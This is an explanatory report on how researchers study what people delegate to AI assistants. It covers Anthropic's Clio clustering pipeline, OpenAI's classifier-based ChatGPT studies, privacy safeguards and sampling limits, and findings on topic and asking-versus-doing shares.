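# What People Delegate to AI Chatbots and Assistants: The Evidence from Usage Studies

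## What is a usage study, and what counts as delegating to an assistant?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are programs that respond to requests in ordinary language. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that 700 million users were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. In a usage study, researchers take a sample of recorded exchanges between people and an assistant and sort them by what people wanted. A survey relies instead on what people report about their habits, and a laboratory test gives people tasks that the experimenter picked. Most of the large usage studies have been published since late 2024 by the companies that run the assistants.

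People ask AI assistants for very different kinds of help. Someone back from a hospital appointment asks what "idiopathic" means. A tenant pastes in a landlord's letter in Portuguese and asks for an English translation. A baker asks the assistant to build a website with a menu and an order form and put it online.

The hospital patient's question is a consultation, because she wants information and will decide for herself what to do with it. The tenant has set a bounded task. The assistant does the work, but the letter determines nearly everything about the result, and a bilingual friend could check it line by line. The baker has stated a broad goal and left most of the choices open, including the layout, the wording, the software and the hosting company. Anthropic draws the same contrast in its June 2026 Economic Index report, observing that building a website leaves much more to Claude's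 judgment than translating a document does.

Delegation means asking an assistant to do work, as opposed to asking it for information or advice. By this definition, the letter and the website count as delegation, but the medical term does not. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction between production and consultation in *The Shift to Agentic AI*.

Asking an assistant for information is hard to separate cleanly from delegating a task to it. OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into asking (the user seeks information or advice), doing (the user wants an output or an action) and expressing (neither). In the data dictionary for its recurring ChatGPT statistics, OpenAI gives "How do I create a budget for this quarter?" as an example of asking. "Create a budget for this quarter" would presumably count as doing, though a person with the same budgeting problem could type either.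 Explanations are also something an assistant produces, and Anthropic includes them in its list of the outputs of Claude conversations, along with documents and scripts.

Knowing that somebody delegated a task also doesn't reveal how much they handed over. "Doing" covers both the letter and the website. Anthropic separates automation, where the user gives little input, from augmentation, where the conversation is more collaborative, but these labels don't measure the size of the task either. Its stock example of automation is "translate this document", which is a narrow task. The baker could get her website from a single prompt or spend an afternoon going back and forth over it, and her goal would be equally broad either way.

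### The terms that the studies use

A **conversation** is a whole exchange between a user and an assistant. A **message** is one text from the user, and a **turn** is one user message together with the assistant's response. Suppose the baker asks for her site, then for a darker background, then for her opening hours at the top of the page. She has had one conversation and sent three messages, and only the opening one states a broad goal. (Anthropic often writes "session" where the user is working in one of its coding or office tools.)

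**API traffic** consists of requests that software sends to a model. For example, a shop might run a program that forwards every customer email to Claude and files the email according to the reply, without anyone typing into a chat window. Anthropic (2026) describes its API data as mostly business use, and its data from Claude.ai, the chat site, as consumer use.

An **agentic tool** is an assistant that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files or using websites. Examples include OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork. A plain chatbot could write the text and code for the bakery's site, but the baker would have to create the files and publish them, which an agentic tool could do with the right permissions. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories are not sharply separated, because ChatGPT can browse the web and execute code, and some people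 use Codex just to talk.

**Output tokens** are the units of text a model generates. Chatterji and colleagues give a rule of thumb that one token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, though this varies with how a model splits text. Researchers use output tokens to measure how much work a model does, because counting turns would treat a one-line answer and a forty-page report as equal. Volume is a rough proxy for value at best, since a long-winded answer may be worth less than a short one. Anthropic's June 2026 report uses a broader token measure, which counts the text Claude processes as well as the text it generates, including its internal reasoning.

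In these studies, a **classifier** is a language model with written instructions for labelling a message or conversation. The instructions can be very short. To identify work-related messages, OpenAI tells a model to label the user's last message 1 if it seems likely to be part of a job and 0 if not. The instructions give "Rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of a 1 and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of a 0. The model also receives earlier messages for context, and no researcher reads any of the messages. OpenAI cautions in its data dictionary that the categories are inferences about behaviour, not users' own reports.

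**O*NET** (Occupational Information Network) is the US government's database of occupations and their tasks. It has several levels of detail, and studies use different ones. Anthropic matches conversations to narrow tasks, such as modifying software to correct errors, while OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) uses 165 broader work activities, such as preparing instructional materials. An O*NET label describes the work requested, not the user's job, so a nurse who asks for help with a faulty script will probably fall under a programmer's task. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify users' jobs.

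### Four kinds of evidence

Company logs are the richest source because the company that runs the assistant holds the text of the exchanges, along with the time, the user's plan and the account's country, and can draw a random sample from hundreds of millions of people. It can also link the logs to other records. Chatterji and colleagues linked some users' messages to broad categories of employment and education inside a secure data room. Anthropic linked about 9,700 respondents' survey answers to a random sample of up to 20 sessions each.

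Usage logs don't record what happens outside the product. A researcher can tell from a log that Claude translated a landlord's letter, but not whether the tenant relied on the translation, took it to a lawyer, or had already tried the same letter in ChatGPT. The companies also deliberately exclude a lot of data. For their main sample of messages, Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, users who had opted out of model training, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and all business and education plans. Outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the raw text. OpenAI's published classifier prompts help, but readers still have to take the labels largely on trust.

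Anyone can read public conversation datasets, relabel them and test a classifier against them, and Chatterji and colleagues validated their own prompts on such data. One of these datasets, WildChat, contains conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models and agreed that researchers could publish the exchanges. Johnston and colleagues point to a newer one, SWE-chat, which holds real sessions between open-source developers and coding agents. Public datasets are a poor basis for claims about the typical user, though, because people who seek out a free research chatbot are unlikely to be average, and people who know that strangers will read the exchange may hesitate to paste in a medical letter.

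Donated conversations come from people who export their own chat history and give it to researchers. Researchers can then ask donors what the task was, why they asked, and what they did with the answer. No other kind of evidence connects the text to its purpose so directly. But donors are volunteers, they can remove anything embarrassing before sharing their history, and recruiting them is slow, so samples tend to be small.

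Surveys can reach people who never use an assistant, cover every product at once, and are the obvious way to learn about motives and expectations, but they are poor evidence of what people typed. Chatterji and colleagues cite research that gives reason to expect bias in self-reports of AI use, and note that the surveys before their study could not directly track the quantity or nature of conversations. A company's survey of its own customers may also not represent the general population. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own survey, whose respondents were Claude users who chose to answer. It also dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions from the linked analysis.

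Some widely read lists of "what people use AI for" belong to none of these kinds. Zao-Sanders (2025) collected and labelled posts from Reddit, Quora and online articles by hand, which captures what people like to write about. Chatterji and colleagues think this method likely gave an unrepresentative mix of uses, and they seem to be right.

### The main studies

Anthropic's Economic Index began in February 2025 with a paper by Handa and colleagues, who matched Claude conversations to O*NET tasks. A second report followed in March. In September 2025 Anthropic added data on geography and businesses' API traffic. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) introduced ratings it calls "primitives", including task complexity, how much autonomy the user gives Claude, and whether Claude succeeds. A fifth report, listed in Anthropic's *Economic Research* as *Learning curves*, covers a week in February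 2026. The June 2026 report replaced one-week samples with continuous sampling and added a label for each conversation's main output. Anthropic dates the latest update of its Index page to 26 June 2026.

OpenAI's study by Chatterji and colleagues appeared in September 2025. OpenAI (2026) turned it into a regular series, OpenAI Signals, in February 2026 and promised quarterly updates. Version 3.0, released on 26 October 2026, extends the series to September. Microsoft's 2025 paper by Tomlinson and colleagues covers its Copilot assistant. The Codex study by Johnston and colleagues, from June 2026, covers an agentic tool.

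| Publisher and study | Published | Period covered | Sample | Product | Unit counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first Economic Index paper | February 2025 | Winter 2024–25 | Over 4 million conversations | Claude.ai | Conversation |
| Anthropic, second Index report | March 2025 | March 2025 | 1 million conversations | Claude.ai | Conversation |
| Microsoft, Tomlinson and colleagues | July 2025 | January to September 2024 | 200,000 conversations | Bing Copilot | Conversation |
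| Anthropic, third Index report | September 2025 | August 2025 | 1 million conversations and 1 million API transcripts | Claude.ai, API | Conversation; API transcript |
| OpenAI, Chatterji and colleagues | September 2025 | May 2024 to June 2025 (main sample) | About 1.1 million conversations, one message from each | ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Message |
| Anthropic, fourth Index report | January 2026 | November 2025 | One week of traffic | Claude.ai, API | Conversation; API transcript |
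| OpenAI, Signals 1.0 | February 2026 | July 2024 to December 2025 | 100,000 messages a month | ChatGPT consumer plans | Message |
| Anthropic, fifth Index report | March 2026 | 5 to 12 February 2026 | One week of traffic | Claude.ai, API | Conversation; API transcript |
| Anthropic, sixth Index report | June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Continuous daily sample | Claude chat, Cowork, Claude Code, API | Conversation; API transcript |
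| OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues | June 2026 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 3% or 4% of users for some measures, 0.1% of individual accounts for time estimates | Codex, with ChatGPT for comparison | User, turn, output token |
| OpenAI, Signals 3.0 | October 2026 | July 2024 to September 2026 | 1 million messages a month | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Message |

Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* gives the monthly sample size for Signals 3.0 and reports that each release so far has revised earlier months, so a Signals figure is only meaningful with its version number.

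Two studies from 2026 cover narrower groups of users. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) ask how often ChatGPT users seek help with tasks that historically belonged to another occupation. They used more than 800,000 work-related messages from people in the United States, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. Anthropic's study of how researchers use Claude, released on 5 November, covers 207,049 sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

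Percentages from different rows of the table are not directly comparable, because the studies count different units and cover different populations. A conversation of thirty messages counts once in the Economic Index but has thirty chances of entering a random sample of messages, so the choice of unit alone can change a result. Signals excludes business accounts and Codex, and OpenAI warns that it therefore likely underrepresents business and technical use. Johnston and colleagues include OpenAI's own staff, who have no limit on how much AI they may use at work, but do not regard them as typical.

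Understanding delegation requires evidence on three questions. The first is what people ask for, which topic labels, O*NET tasks and lists of outputs address. The second is who does the work, which depends on whether the user wants an answer or a finished product and how involved she stays while the assistant produces it. The third is how broad the requests are, such as whether people mostly ask the assistant to translate a letter or to create a website for a bakery.

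## How can millions of conversations be analysed without people reading them?

Anthropic and OpenAI have language models read the conversations, and their researchers work with the resulting labels, short descriptions and counts. The main reason is privacy, since people send assistants medical histories and confidential business documents. Another is that no team could read millions of messages a day. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Clio* that some of the material could distress the people reading it.

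The two companies' systems discard different information. For example, suppose the tenant with the Portuguese letter sends three messages. She first pastes in the letter and asks for an English translation. In the letter, Rui Tavares raises the rent on her flat at 14 Rua das Flores. She then asks, "Can he raise it that much?" Finally, she asks for a polite reply saying that she can't pay the new rent.

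### How Clio sorts conversations

Anthropic built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to find out what people use Claude for without listing the uses beforehand. It used Clio for the first Economic Index, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights.

A run begins with a random sample. Anthropic can sample conversations directly, which gives long and short ones the same chance of selection, or sample Claude's responses and keep one per conversation, which makes long conversations more likely to be included. To study general Claude use, Tamkin and colleagues used the first method to sample one million conversations from a single week in October 2024, excluding those of business customers.

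A small, cheap model (Claude 3 Haiku in the 2024 version) then reads each conversation and answers questions about it. Anthropic calls the answers facets. One question is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", and the instructions tell the model to answer in at most two sentences, without names, locations or any other proper nouns. Simple facets, such as the number of turns, don't need a model. The tenant's conversation might be summarised as a request to translate a landlord's letter about a rent increase and draft a reply, leaving out Rui Tavares's name and the street. The summary may also omit her question about whether the increase is allowed, because summaries sometimes leave out part of a request, mainly when a conversation is long and covers several topics.

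Next, another model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, so each summary can be treated as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where nearby points mean similar things. Clio groups the points with a standard algorithm called k-means. An analyst chooses a number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm starts with *k* centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until little changes. In effect it looks for clusters that make this sum small:

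Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍c(i)₎‖²

Here xᵢ is the position of summary *i*, and μ₍c(i)₎ is the centre of its cluster. The tenant's summary will probably end up close to other summaries about landlords or to others about translation. Tamkin and colleagues use up to many thousands of clusters but don't publish the exact values of *k*, because people running coordinated abuse could use them to keep their activity too small to form its own cluster.

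A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names the clusters. It receives 50 summaries from inside a cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside summaries help it choose a name that distinguishes the cluster from similar ones. The tenant's cluster, for example, might be named "Translate and answer letters about housing".

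Thousands of clusters are still too many to browse, so Claude arranges them into a hierarchy. It looks at neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, proposes broader categories, merges near-duplicates, and assigns each cluster to the category that fits best. It then renames each category to match what ended up in it. The number of categories shrinks by roughly the same factor at each level. With *L* levels, the target is

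n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 10 categories at the top and three levels in all, the number of categories is multiplied by (10/1,000)^(1/2), or one tenth, at each step up, so the middle level has about 100.

When conversations are grouped into broader categories, information about the size of a request can be lost. In one example that Tamkin and colleagues took from the public WildChat dataset, a user asks for a caption for a social media video. The lowest-level cluster is accurately described as being about writing social media captions, but the top-level category is "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs", which suggests a much larger task. The names of top-level categories can therefore mislead anyone trying to work out how much people delegate.

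Analysts can explore the finished hierarchy as a tree or a map and colour it by other facets, such as language. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that the whole process costs about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

To test whether Clio preserves the topics of conversations, the researchers had Claude generate 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered them, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a further 19,488 artificial conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers think this was partly because Claude was evasive both when writing the conversations and when sorting them.

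These results are good, but the test was probably easy. Claude wrote each artificial conversation to fit one narrow subcategory, whereas real users often change subject. Clio also had the list of 20 topics for the final step. The scores are evidence that summarising and clustering preserve the subject of a conversation, but when Clio creates its own top-level categories, there is no single correct answer to score it against.

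### How much private information gets through

Clio has four safeguards. The model that summarises conversations must leave out private details, and so must the model that names clusters. Clio drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, so one person who asks the same question 500 times can't produce a cluster alone. Finally, a model removes any cluster whose description still contains private information.

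Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 real conversations, using a model to rate the privacy of the text at each stage from 1 (least private) to 5. A text that could identify an individual gets a 1, and one that points to a specific organisation or small community gets a 2. A 3 means the details might narrow it down to a few thousand people, which the researchers consider acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations got a 1 or a 2, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. Almost all the final cluster descriptions got a 5, and the rest got a 4. The tenant's original letter would surely get a 1, and the name of her cluster would get a 5.

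The main weakness of this measurement is that a language model did the rating. The researchers tested it on 1,237 examples, and it classified 98% of them correctly as private or not. But they made the private examples by inserting fictional personal details into harmless cluster descriptions, so the test is weaker evidence about leaks that look different. Clio also lacks a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published results. Tamkin and colleagues say such guarantees are hard to apply to free text.

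Before Anthropic published a set of clusters in August 2026, it gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from them. They couldn't identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic doesn't count that as a breach, but it plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that its layered safeguards can fail. They doubt that the August audit settles the matter.

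People do read some conversations. Anthropic says on its help page that Clio gives employees no access to raw conversations, but this describes its use for research. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. To check the summaries in the 2024 paper, people read 200 conversations, half picked at random and half flagged as potentially harmful.

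### How OpenAI's pipeline works

OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT has no clustering step. Chatterji and colleagues took only one message from each conversation, so their sample could include at most one of the tenant's three messages. They weighted the sample to match the total number of messages people sent each day.

A language model called Privacy Filter first strips personal information from the text, which should remove the landlord's name and the address. Chatterji and colleagues report that its results agreed substantially with human judgment in internal analyses, but they don't give a leakage rate that can be compared with Clio's. The researchers' software also doesn't display messages, so nobody can look at one by accident.

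A second model, gpt-5-mini for nearly all the labels, then classifies the message. It also receives the ten preceding messages, because many messages can't be understood on their own. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for cultural activities to do with teenagers and later types "10 more". They truncate every message to 5,000 characters to keep the input manageable, so the classifier would receive only the beginning of a long contract or report.

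The classifier must choose from lists that the researchers wrote in advance. The longest, an extended list of O*NET work activities, has 333 categories. These are the labels that the tenant's messages would probably receive:

| Message drawn | Related to work? | Kind of message | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to translate the letter | No | Doing | Translation |
| "Can he raise it that much?" | No | Asking | Specific information |
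| Request for a polite reply | No | Doing | Personal writing or communication |

A single draw records the tenant as either delegating or asking for information, although she did both. Across a million draws, this doesn't distort the overall shares much, but researchers can't use the sample to study how people move between asking and delegating within a conversation. Clio processes the whole exchange and can count its turns, but it compresses the three requests into one summary.

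OpenAI also wanted to know how use varies with people's jobs, which messages don't reliably reveal. It used a data clean room, a secure environment where two parties can run agreed calculations on their combined data without seeing each other's records. A vendor collected publicly available information on the industry, broad occupation, seniority, company size and highest degree of about 130,000 ChatGPT users. OpenAI supplied labels for 1.58 million of their messages, along with a second sample capped at six messages per user so that the heaviest users wouldn't dominate.

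A committee of six coauthors, and then the data partner, had to approve every query that touched the employment data. The partner allowed only results that covered at least 100 users. Chatterji and colleagues explain that if the sample contained 99 anaesthesiologists, they would be either left out of the results or counted in a wider group such as medical professionals. The vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

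With a minimum group size of 100 and a sample of 130,000, an occupation appears separately only if it accounts for at least about one user in 1,300. Breaking the results down further, for example by both occupation and seniority, makes the groups smaller, so more of them fall below the minimum. The researchers warn that the sample may not represent all users, since employment data were available for only some of them. It presumably over-represents people whose careers leave traces online, who are more likely to be office workers than, for example, cleaners.

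### Clusters and fixed labels

Clusters are useful because researchers can't list every use in advance. Clio found groups of people who wanted Claude to interpret their dreams, to run a tabletop role-playing game as Dungeon Master, and to model traffic flow. A researcher with a fixed list would have filed most of these under "other" or a vague category like "creative writing". A fixed list might also show that a million people wanted translations, but not that many of the texts were letters from landlords.

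Clusters are much worse for counting. Tamkin and colleagues found that kinds of conversation blend gradually into one another, so k-means has to draw boundaries where none exist. It could put the tenant's summary with the translations in one run and with the housing problems in the next. If enough borderline summaries move, translation appears to become less common even though nobody has changed what they do. Anthropic says in its appendix that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It recommends, rightly, it seems, fixed categories for measuring how common something is and clusters for understanding what each category contains.

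Each conversation also goes into only one cluster. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations in May 2026 covered more than one topic.

Fixed questions can also mislead, because a model will answer them even when they don't apply. Anthropic gives the invented example of a study of users' attitudes to running, in which Claude might conclude that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Similarly, a classifier that had to state which decision the user left to Claude would find one in every conversation, including the one about what "idiopathic" means. Anthropic recommends letting the classifier answer that there is nothing to report.

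The cluster names are also biased. Anthropic's prompts encourage Claude to be specific about harm, and state a slight preference for clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps catch abuse, but in research it can lead Claude to label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", one of Anthropic's own examples.

The Economic Index uses both methods. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) asked Claude fixed questions about each transcript, such as whether it was for work, coursework or personal use. They report the answers alongside O*NET tasks and groups of similar requests found in the data. Most findings about how much people delegate come from fixed questions, so they depend heavily on how the researchers worded the options.

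### Daily samples and linked surveys

The Economic Index used one-week samples until June 2026, and a single week may be unusual. Anthropic notes, for example, that the February 2026 sample coincided with the release of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. New models attract people who want to try them out, so a researcher who compares that week with one in November can't easily separate temporary curiosity from a lasting change in habits.

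Anthropic now samples conversations every day, so it can track usage by the hour. On 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and two days later they had dropped sharply. A report based on that week alone would have overstated how much people usually use Claude for tax help. With continuous data, researchers can see that such a spike is temporary and average over it. The released figures are monthly, so outsiders get only part of this benefit.

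Anthropic linked the June report's survey answers to usage by sampling up to 20 of each respondent's sessions from Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code between mid-May and early June. From each sample, it calculated measures such as the share of sessions it classified as automated, then related these to the survey answers for groups of people. It merged occupations that had few respondents with others to protect their privacy. In a separate interview programme, Anthropic tells participants that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use.

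Twenty sessions give only a rough picture of one person. If a share *p* of someone's sessions are automated and Anthropic draws *n* of them independently, the standard error (the typical sampling error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). For someone who automates half her sessions, this is about 11 percentage points with 20 sessions and 22 with five. That is far too imprecise to describe her, which is why Anthropic set a minimum of five sessions. But the errors largely cancel out across 9,700 respondents, so comparisons between large groups are still meaningful.

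The public employment records used in OpenAI's clean room required no effort from users, so nobody was left out for ignoring a questionnaire. But the records don't show what people want or expect. Anthropic's survey does, though only for the minority of people willing to answer it.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't compare the labels with the conversations, so nobody reading the published data could tell if Clio had described the tenant's conversation as a request for legal advice. Anthropic's own researchers can check the labels only slightly better. In an account of a pilot with outside research groups, Anthropic admits that errors caused by badly worded questions are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying text.

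The pilot is the most serious attempt so far to give outsiders more than published tables. In spring 2026, groups at Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each wrote their own questions to run through Clio on roughly 250,000 conversations. They received cluster descriptions and counts. Under the contract, Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy problems, confidential information and advice on breaking its rules, but the groups were free to publish findings that Anthropic might not like.

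The groups first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check whether the answers made sense. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic decided which results the groups could see. It withheld all of Oxford's results for one question because it strongly suspected that the wording was at fault. It also checked every cluster by hand before release, and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each group's clusters.

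Clio can also miss rare uses. If it required, say, 50 conversations per cluster, a use would have to account for at least one in every 5,000 conversations to form its own cluster in a sample of 250,000. Clio drops smaller clusters or merges them with others. K-means may already have put these rare requests into a larger neighbouring cluster, and they are then counted under a name that doesn't fit. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent.

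This probably affects broad delegation more than narrow tasks. The clusters group conversations by subject, and translation requests are similar enough to form one easily. Large, unusual projects may have little subject matter in common, so they may not form a cluster. A lack of visible clusters for such projects is therefore weak evidence that people don't delegate them.

The limits also reflect what the companies decide is safe to release, and those decisions change. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues listed Clio's lack of support for geographic analysis as one of its protections. But the January 2026 Economic Index came with breakdowns by country and region.

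Both companies keep the text of conversations private but publish a good deal of other material. Anthropic has released Clio's prompts, data to accompany the Economic Index, and the exact outputs that the three outside groups received. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) provides a download page with a data dictionary and the Signals figures, which anyone may reuse and adapt with attribution. The 2025 ChatGPT study also comes with labels for 100,000 public WildChat messages. Readers can check those labels, though the classifier may make different mistakes on the private messages behind the published figures.

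## What do people ask ChatGPT for?

People mostly use ChatGPT for things other than work. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025.

Work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, from about 213 million a day in June 2024 to 716 million a day in June 2025. Their share of all messages fell because non-work messages grew eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion a day. With the total growing this fast, several uses of ChatGPT lost share while becoming much more common.

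Chatterji and colleagues find that the shift toward non-work use comes mostly from existing users changing their habits, though newer users also send a higher share of non-work messages. Among people who had signed up by the middle of 2024, the non-work share rose almost exactly in step with the share among all users. Some of these people may have moved their work to an employer's ChatGPT account, which the study leaves out, so the shift doesn't show that AI became less important in their jobs.

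The share of messages sent for work also varies with occupation. Among roughly 40,000 users whose occupation the researchers could link to their messages, people in computer-related jobs sent 57% of their messages for work, compared with 40% for people in non-professional jobs, such as clerical and service work. Both figures are well above the 27% for all users in June 2025, partly because they include earlier months, when work use was more common. People with a public employment record are probably also more inclined than the average user to use ChatGPT for their jobs.

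### Guidance, information and writing

The study's topic classifier assigns each message to one of 24 categories, which the researchers group into seven topics. Three of the topics (practical guidance, seeking information and writing) make up about 77% of messages.

Practical guidance is advice tailored to the user, whereas information should be the same for everyone. In an example from Chatterji and colleagues, a runner who asks for the Boston Marathon qualifying times is seeking information, while one who asks for a training plan suited to her fitness is seeking practical guidance. Writing includes drafting emails and stories, editing, translating and summarising.

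The mix of topics changed a lot within a year:

| Topic | Share of messages, July 2024 | Share a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | About 29% | About 29% |
| Writing | 36% | 24% |
| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help | 12% | About 5% |
| Multimedia | 2% | Just over 7% |

The remaining messages fall under self-expression, such as small talk and role play, or under "other". Technical help's share fell by more than half, but the number of technical help messages seems to have risen from about 54 million to 130 million a day, based on applying the percentages to the daily totals for June of each year. Chatterji and colleagues think programmers may have moved to other software that uses the same models, including coding agents such as Codex.

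Over the whole period, tutoring and teaching accounted for 10.2% of messages, which makes education one of the main uses of ChatGPT. The true share could be higher because the study excludes users who said they were under 18. General how-to advice accounted for 8.5% of messages, and computer programming for only 4.2%.

Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were for games and role play. Zao-Sanders's list had put therapy and companionship first among uses of generative AI. The message data may somewhat understate such use, because a request for help with a letter to an estranged father would probably be classified as writing.

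The topic percentages depend on some fine distinctions. The classifier's instructions give "How do black holes work?" as an example of tutoring and "What is regenerative agriculture?" as an example of specific information. A reasonable person could swap the two labels. The tutoring share would change if the researchers separated the two categories differently, though only a big change would make education a minor use.

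A more serious problem affects one of the study's best-known findings, that about two-thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to modify the user's own text. The figure includes requests for new text. Chatterji and colleagues get it by adding three of the five writing categories: editing or critiquing provided text, translation, and "argument or summary generation". The classifier's instructions define the last category as creating arguments or summaries on topics that the user has *not* provided in detail, with "Write a three-paragraph essay about Abraham Lincoln" as one example.

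The two-thirds figure is therefore probably too high. In the paper's data, argument and summary generation is smaller than either editing or translation, so it can make up at most a third of the three categories' combined total, or 22% of writing messages. That leaves at least 44% for editing and translation, which puts the true share of requests to revise the user's own text between 44% and 67%. The share may be above 44%, because argument and summary generation is the only label that mentions summaries and so could include some requests to summarize a report the user pasted in.

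### Asking, doing and expressing

The topic of a conversation doesn't show whether the user is delegating a task. Someone with a sports injury might ask ChatGPT for advice on how to recover, or ask it to write a recovery plan she can print. Both requests are for practical guidance, but only the second delegates a task.

To separate the two, Chatterji and colleagues also labelled each message as asking, doing or expressing. "What's the difference between correlation and causation?" is asking, and "Rewrite this email to make it more formal" is doing. A user who announces that she got a promotion and wants nothing in return is expressing. Many messages mix these categories. The researchers instructed the classifier to choose doing if a message includes a request for output created mainly by the model, so "Is this rent increase legal, and can you draft a reply?" should count as doing.

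Over the whole sample, 49% of messages were asking, 40% were doing and 11% were expressing. (The paper's conclusion gives 1% for expressing, which must be a misprint, since the three shares have to add up to 100%.)

People delegate much more at work, where 56% of messages were doing, 35% were asking and 9% were expressing. Nearly 35% of all work messages were requests for ChatGPT to do a writing task. That is a little over 60% of doing at work, although the paper's introduction puts the share at nearly three-quarters. For technical help at work, asking (such as for help understanding a bug) was as common as doing (such as having ChatGPT write the code).

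Chatterji and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's economic value comes largely from decision support, meaning advice that helps people do their own work better. They point out that asking grew faster than doing and got better ratings, both from users who clicked thumbs up or down and from a classifier that estimates satisfaction, though the classifier agreed only slightly with human labels. Asking is also more common in highly paid jobs. It made up 47% of work messages from people in computer-related occupations, compared with 32% in non-professional occupations. When the researchers matched work messages to O*NET activities, "making decisions and solving problems" came first or second in every occupation group for which they could rank at least two activities.

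This is decent evidence that people value ChatGPT's advice, but it doesn't show that advice is the main use at work. The study labels 56% of work messages as doing and 35% as asking. The most common O*NET activity in work messages is documenting and recording information, at 13.2%, ahead of making decisions and solving problems, at 10.6%. An O*NET label also doesn't show whether the user or ChatGPT does the work. If a manager has ChatGPT write a memo recommending a supplier, the message could well be labeled as making decisions, even though she has delegated the writing.

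In July 2024, asking and doing each made up about 46% of messages. By late June 2025, asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%, while expressing had grown from just under 8% to 13.8%. People were still delegating far more in total, as doing messages rose from roughly 210 million to 910 million a day, based on June message volumes.

The doing share fell partly because non-work use grew, and people delegate less outside work. Doing messages make up 56% of work messages but only about 31% of non-work messages, by a rough estimate from the study's figures. Doing messages are 40% of the total and split about evenly between work and non-work, so each group is about 20% of all messages. Work therefore accounts for about 36% of the sample (20 ÷ 0.56), and the doing share of the remaining 64% is about 31% (20 ÷ 64).

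Now suppose that these two rates had stayed constant while work fell from 47% to 27% of messages. The overall doing share would have been:

June 2024: 0.47 × 56% + 0.53 × 31% ≈ 43%

June 2025: 0.27 × 56% + 0.73 × 31% ≈ 38%

That is a fall of five percentage points, but the actual fall was more than eleven, so the shift away from work seems to explain less than half of it. The doing share must also have fallen within work, outside work, or both.

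### The 2026 updates

OpenAI Signals provides more recent data. OpenAI says in the first Signals data dictionary that it uses the same classifier prompts as the 2025 study, so the labels should mean roughly the same thing in both.

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) describes the balance between work and non-work use in the first quarter as in line with past trends. Creating written and visual materials was still the most common use at work, but it was declining relative to more specialised tasks. The post lists content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval as the fastest-growing workplace tasks. The decline in written and visual materials and the rapid growth in content creation seem inconsistent unless the two statements use different categories, and the post gives no percentages that would clear this up.

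OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day than they did at the start and have tried twice as many kinds of task, out of 53 that a classifier can recognise. The number of kinds can only go up, because OpenAI counts every one a person has ever tried. Someone who translated one menu in November still counts as a user of translation in May. The six-month figures also come only from people who joined in the first six or seven weeks of the study, because the sample covers accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and activity up to the end of May 2026.

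OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) reports that multimedia is the fastest-growing use of ChatGPT worldwide. It accounted for 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026, and more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI links the increase to the April release of its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

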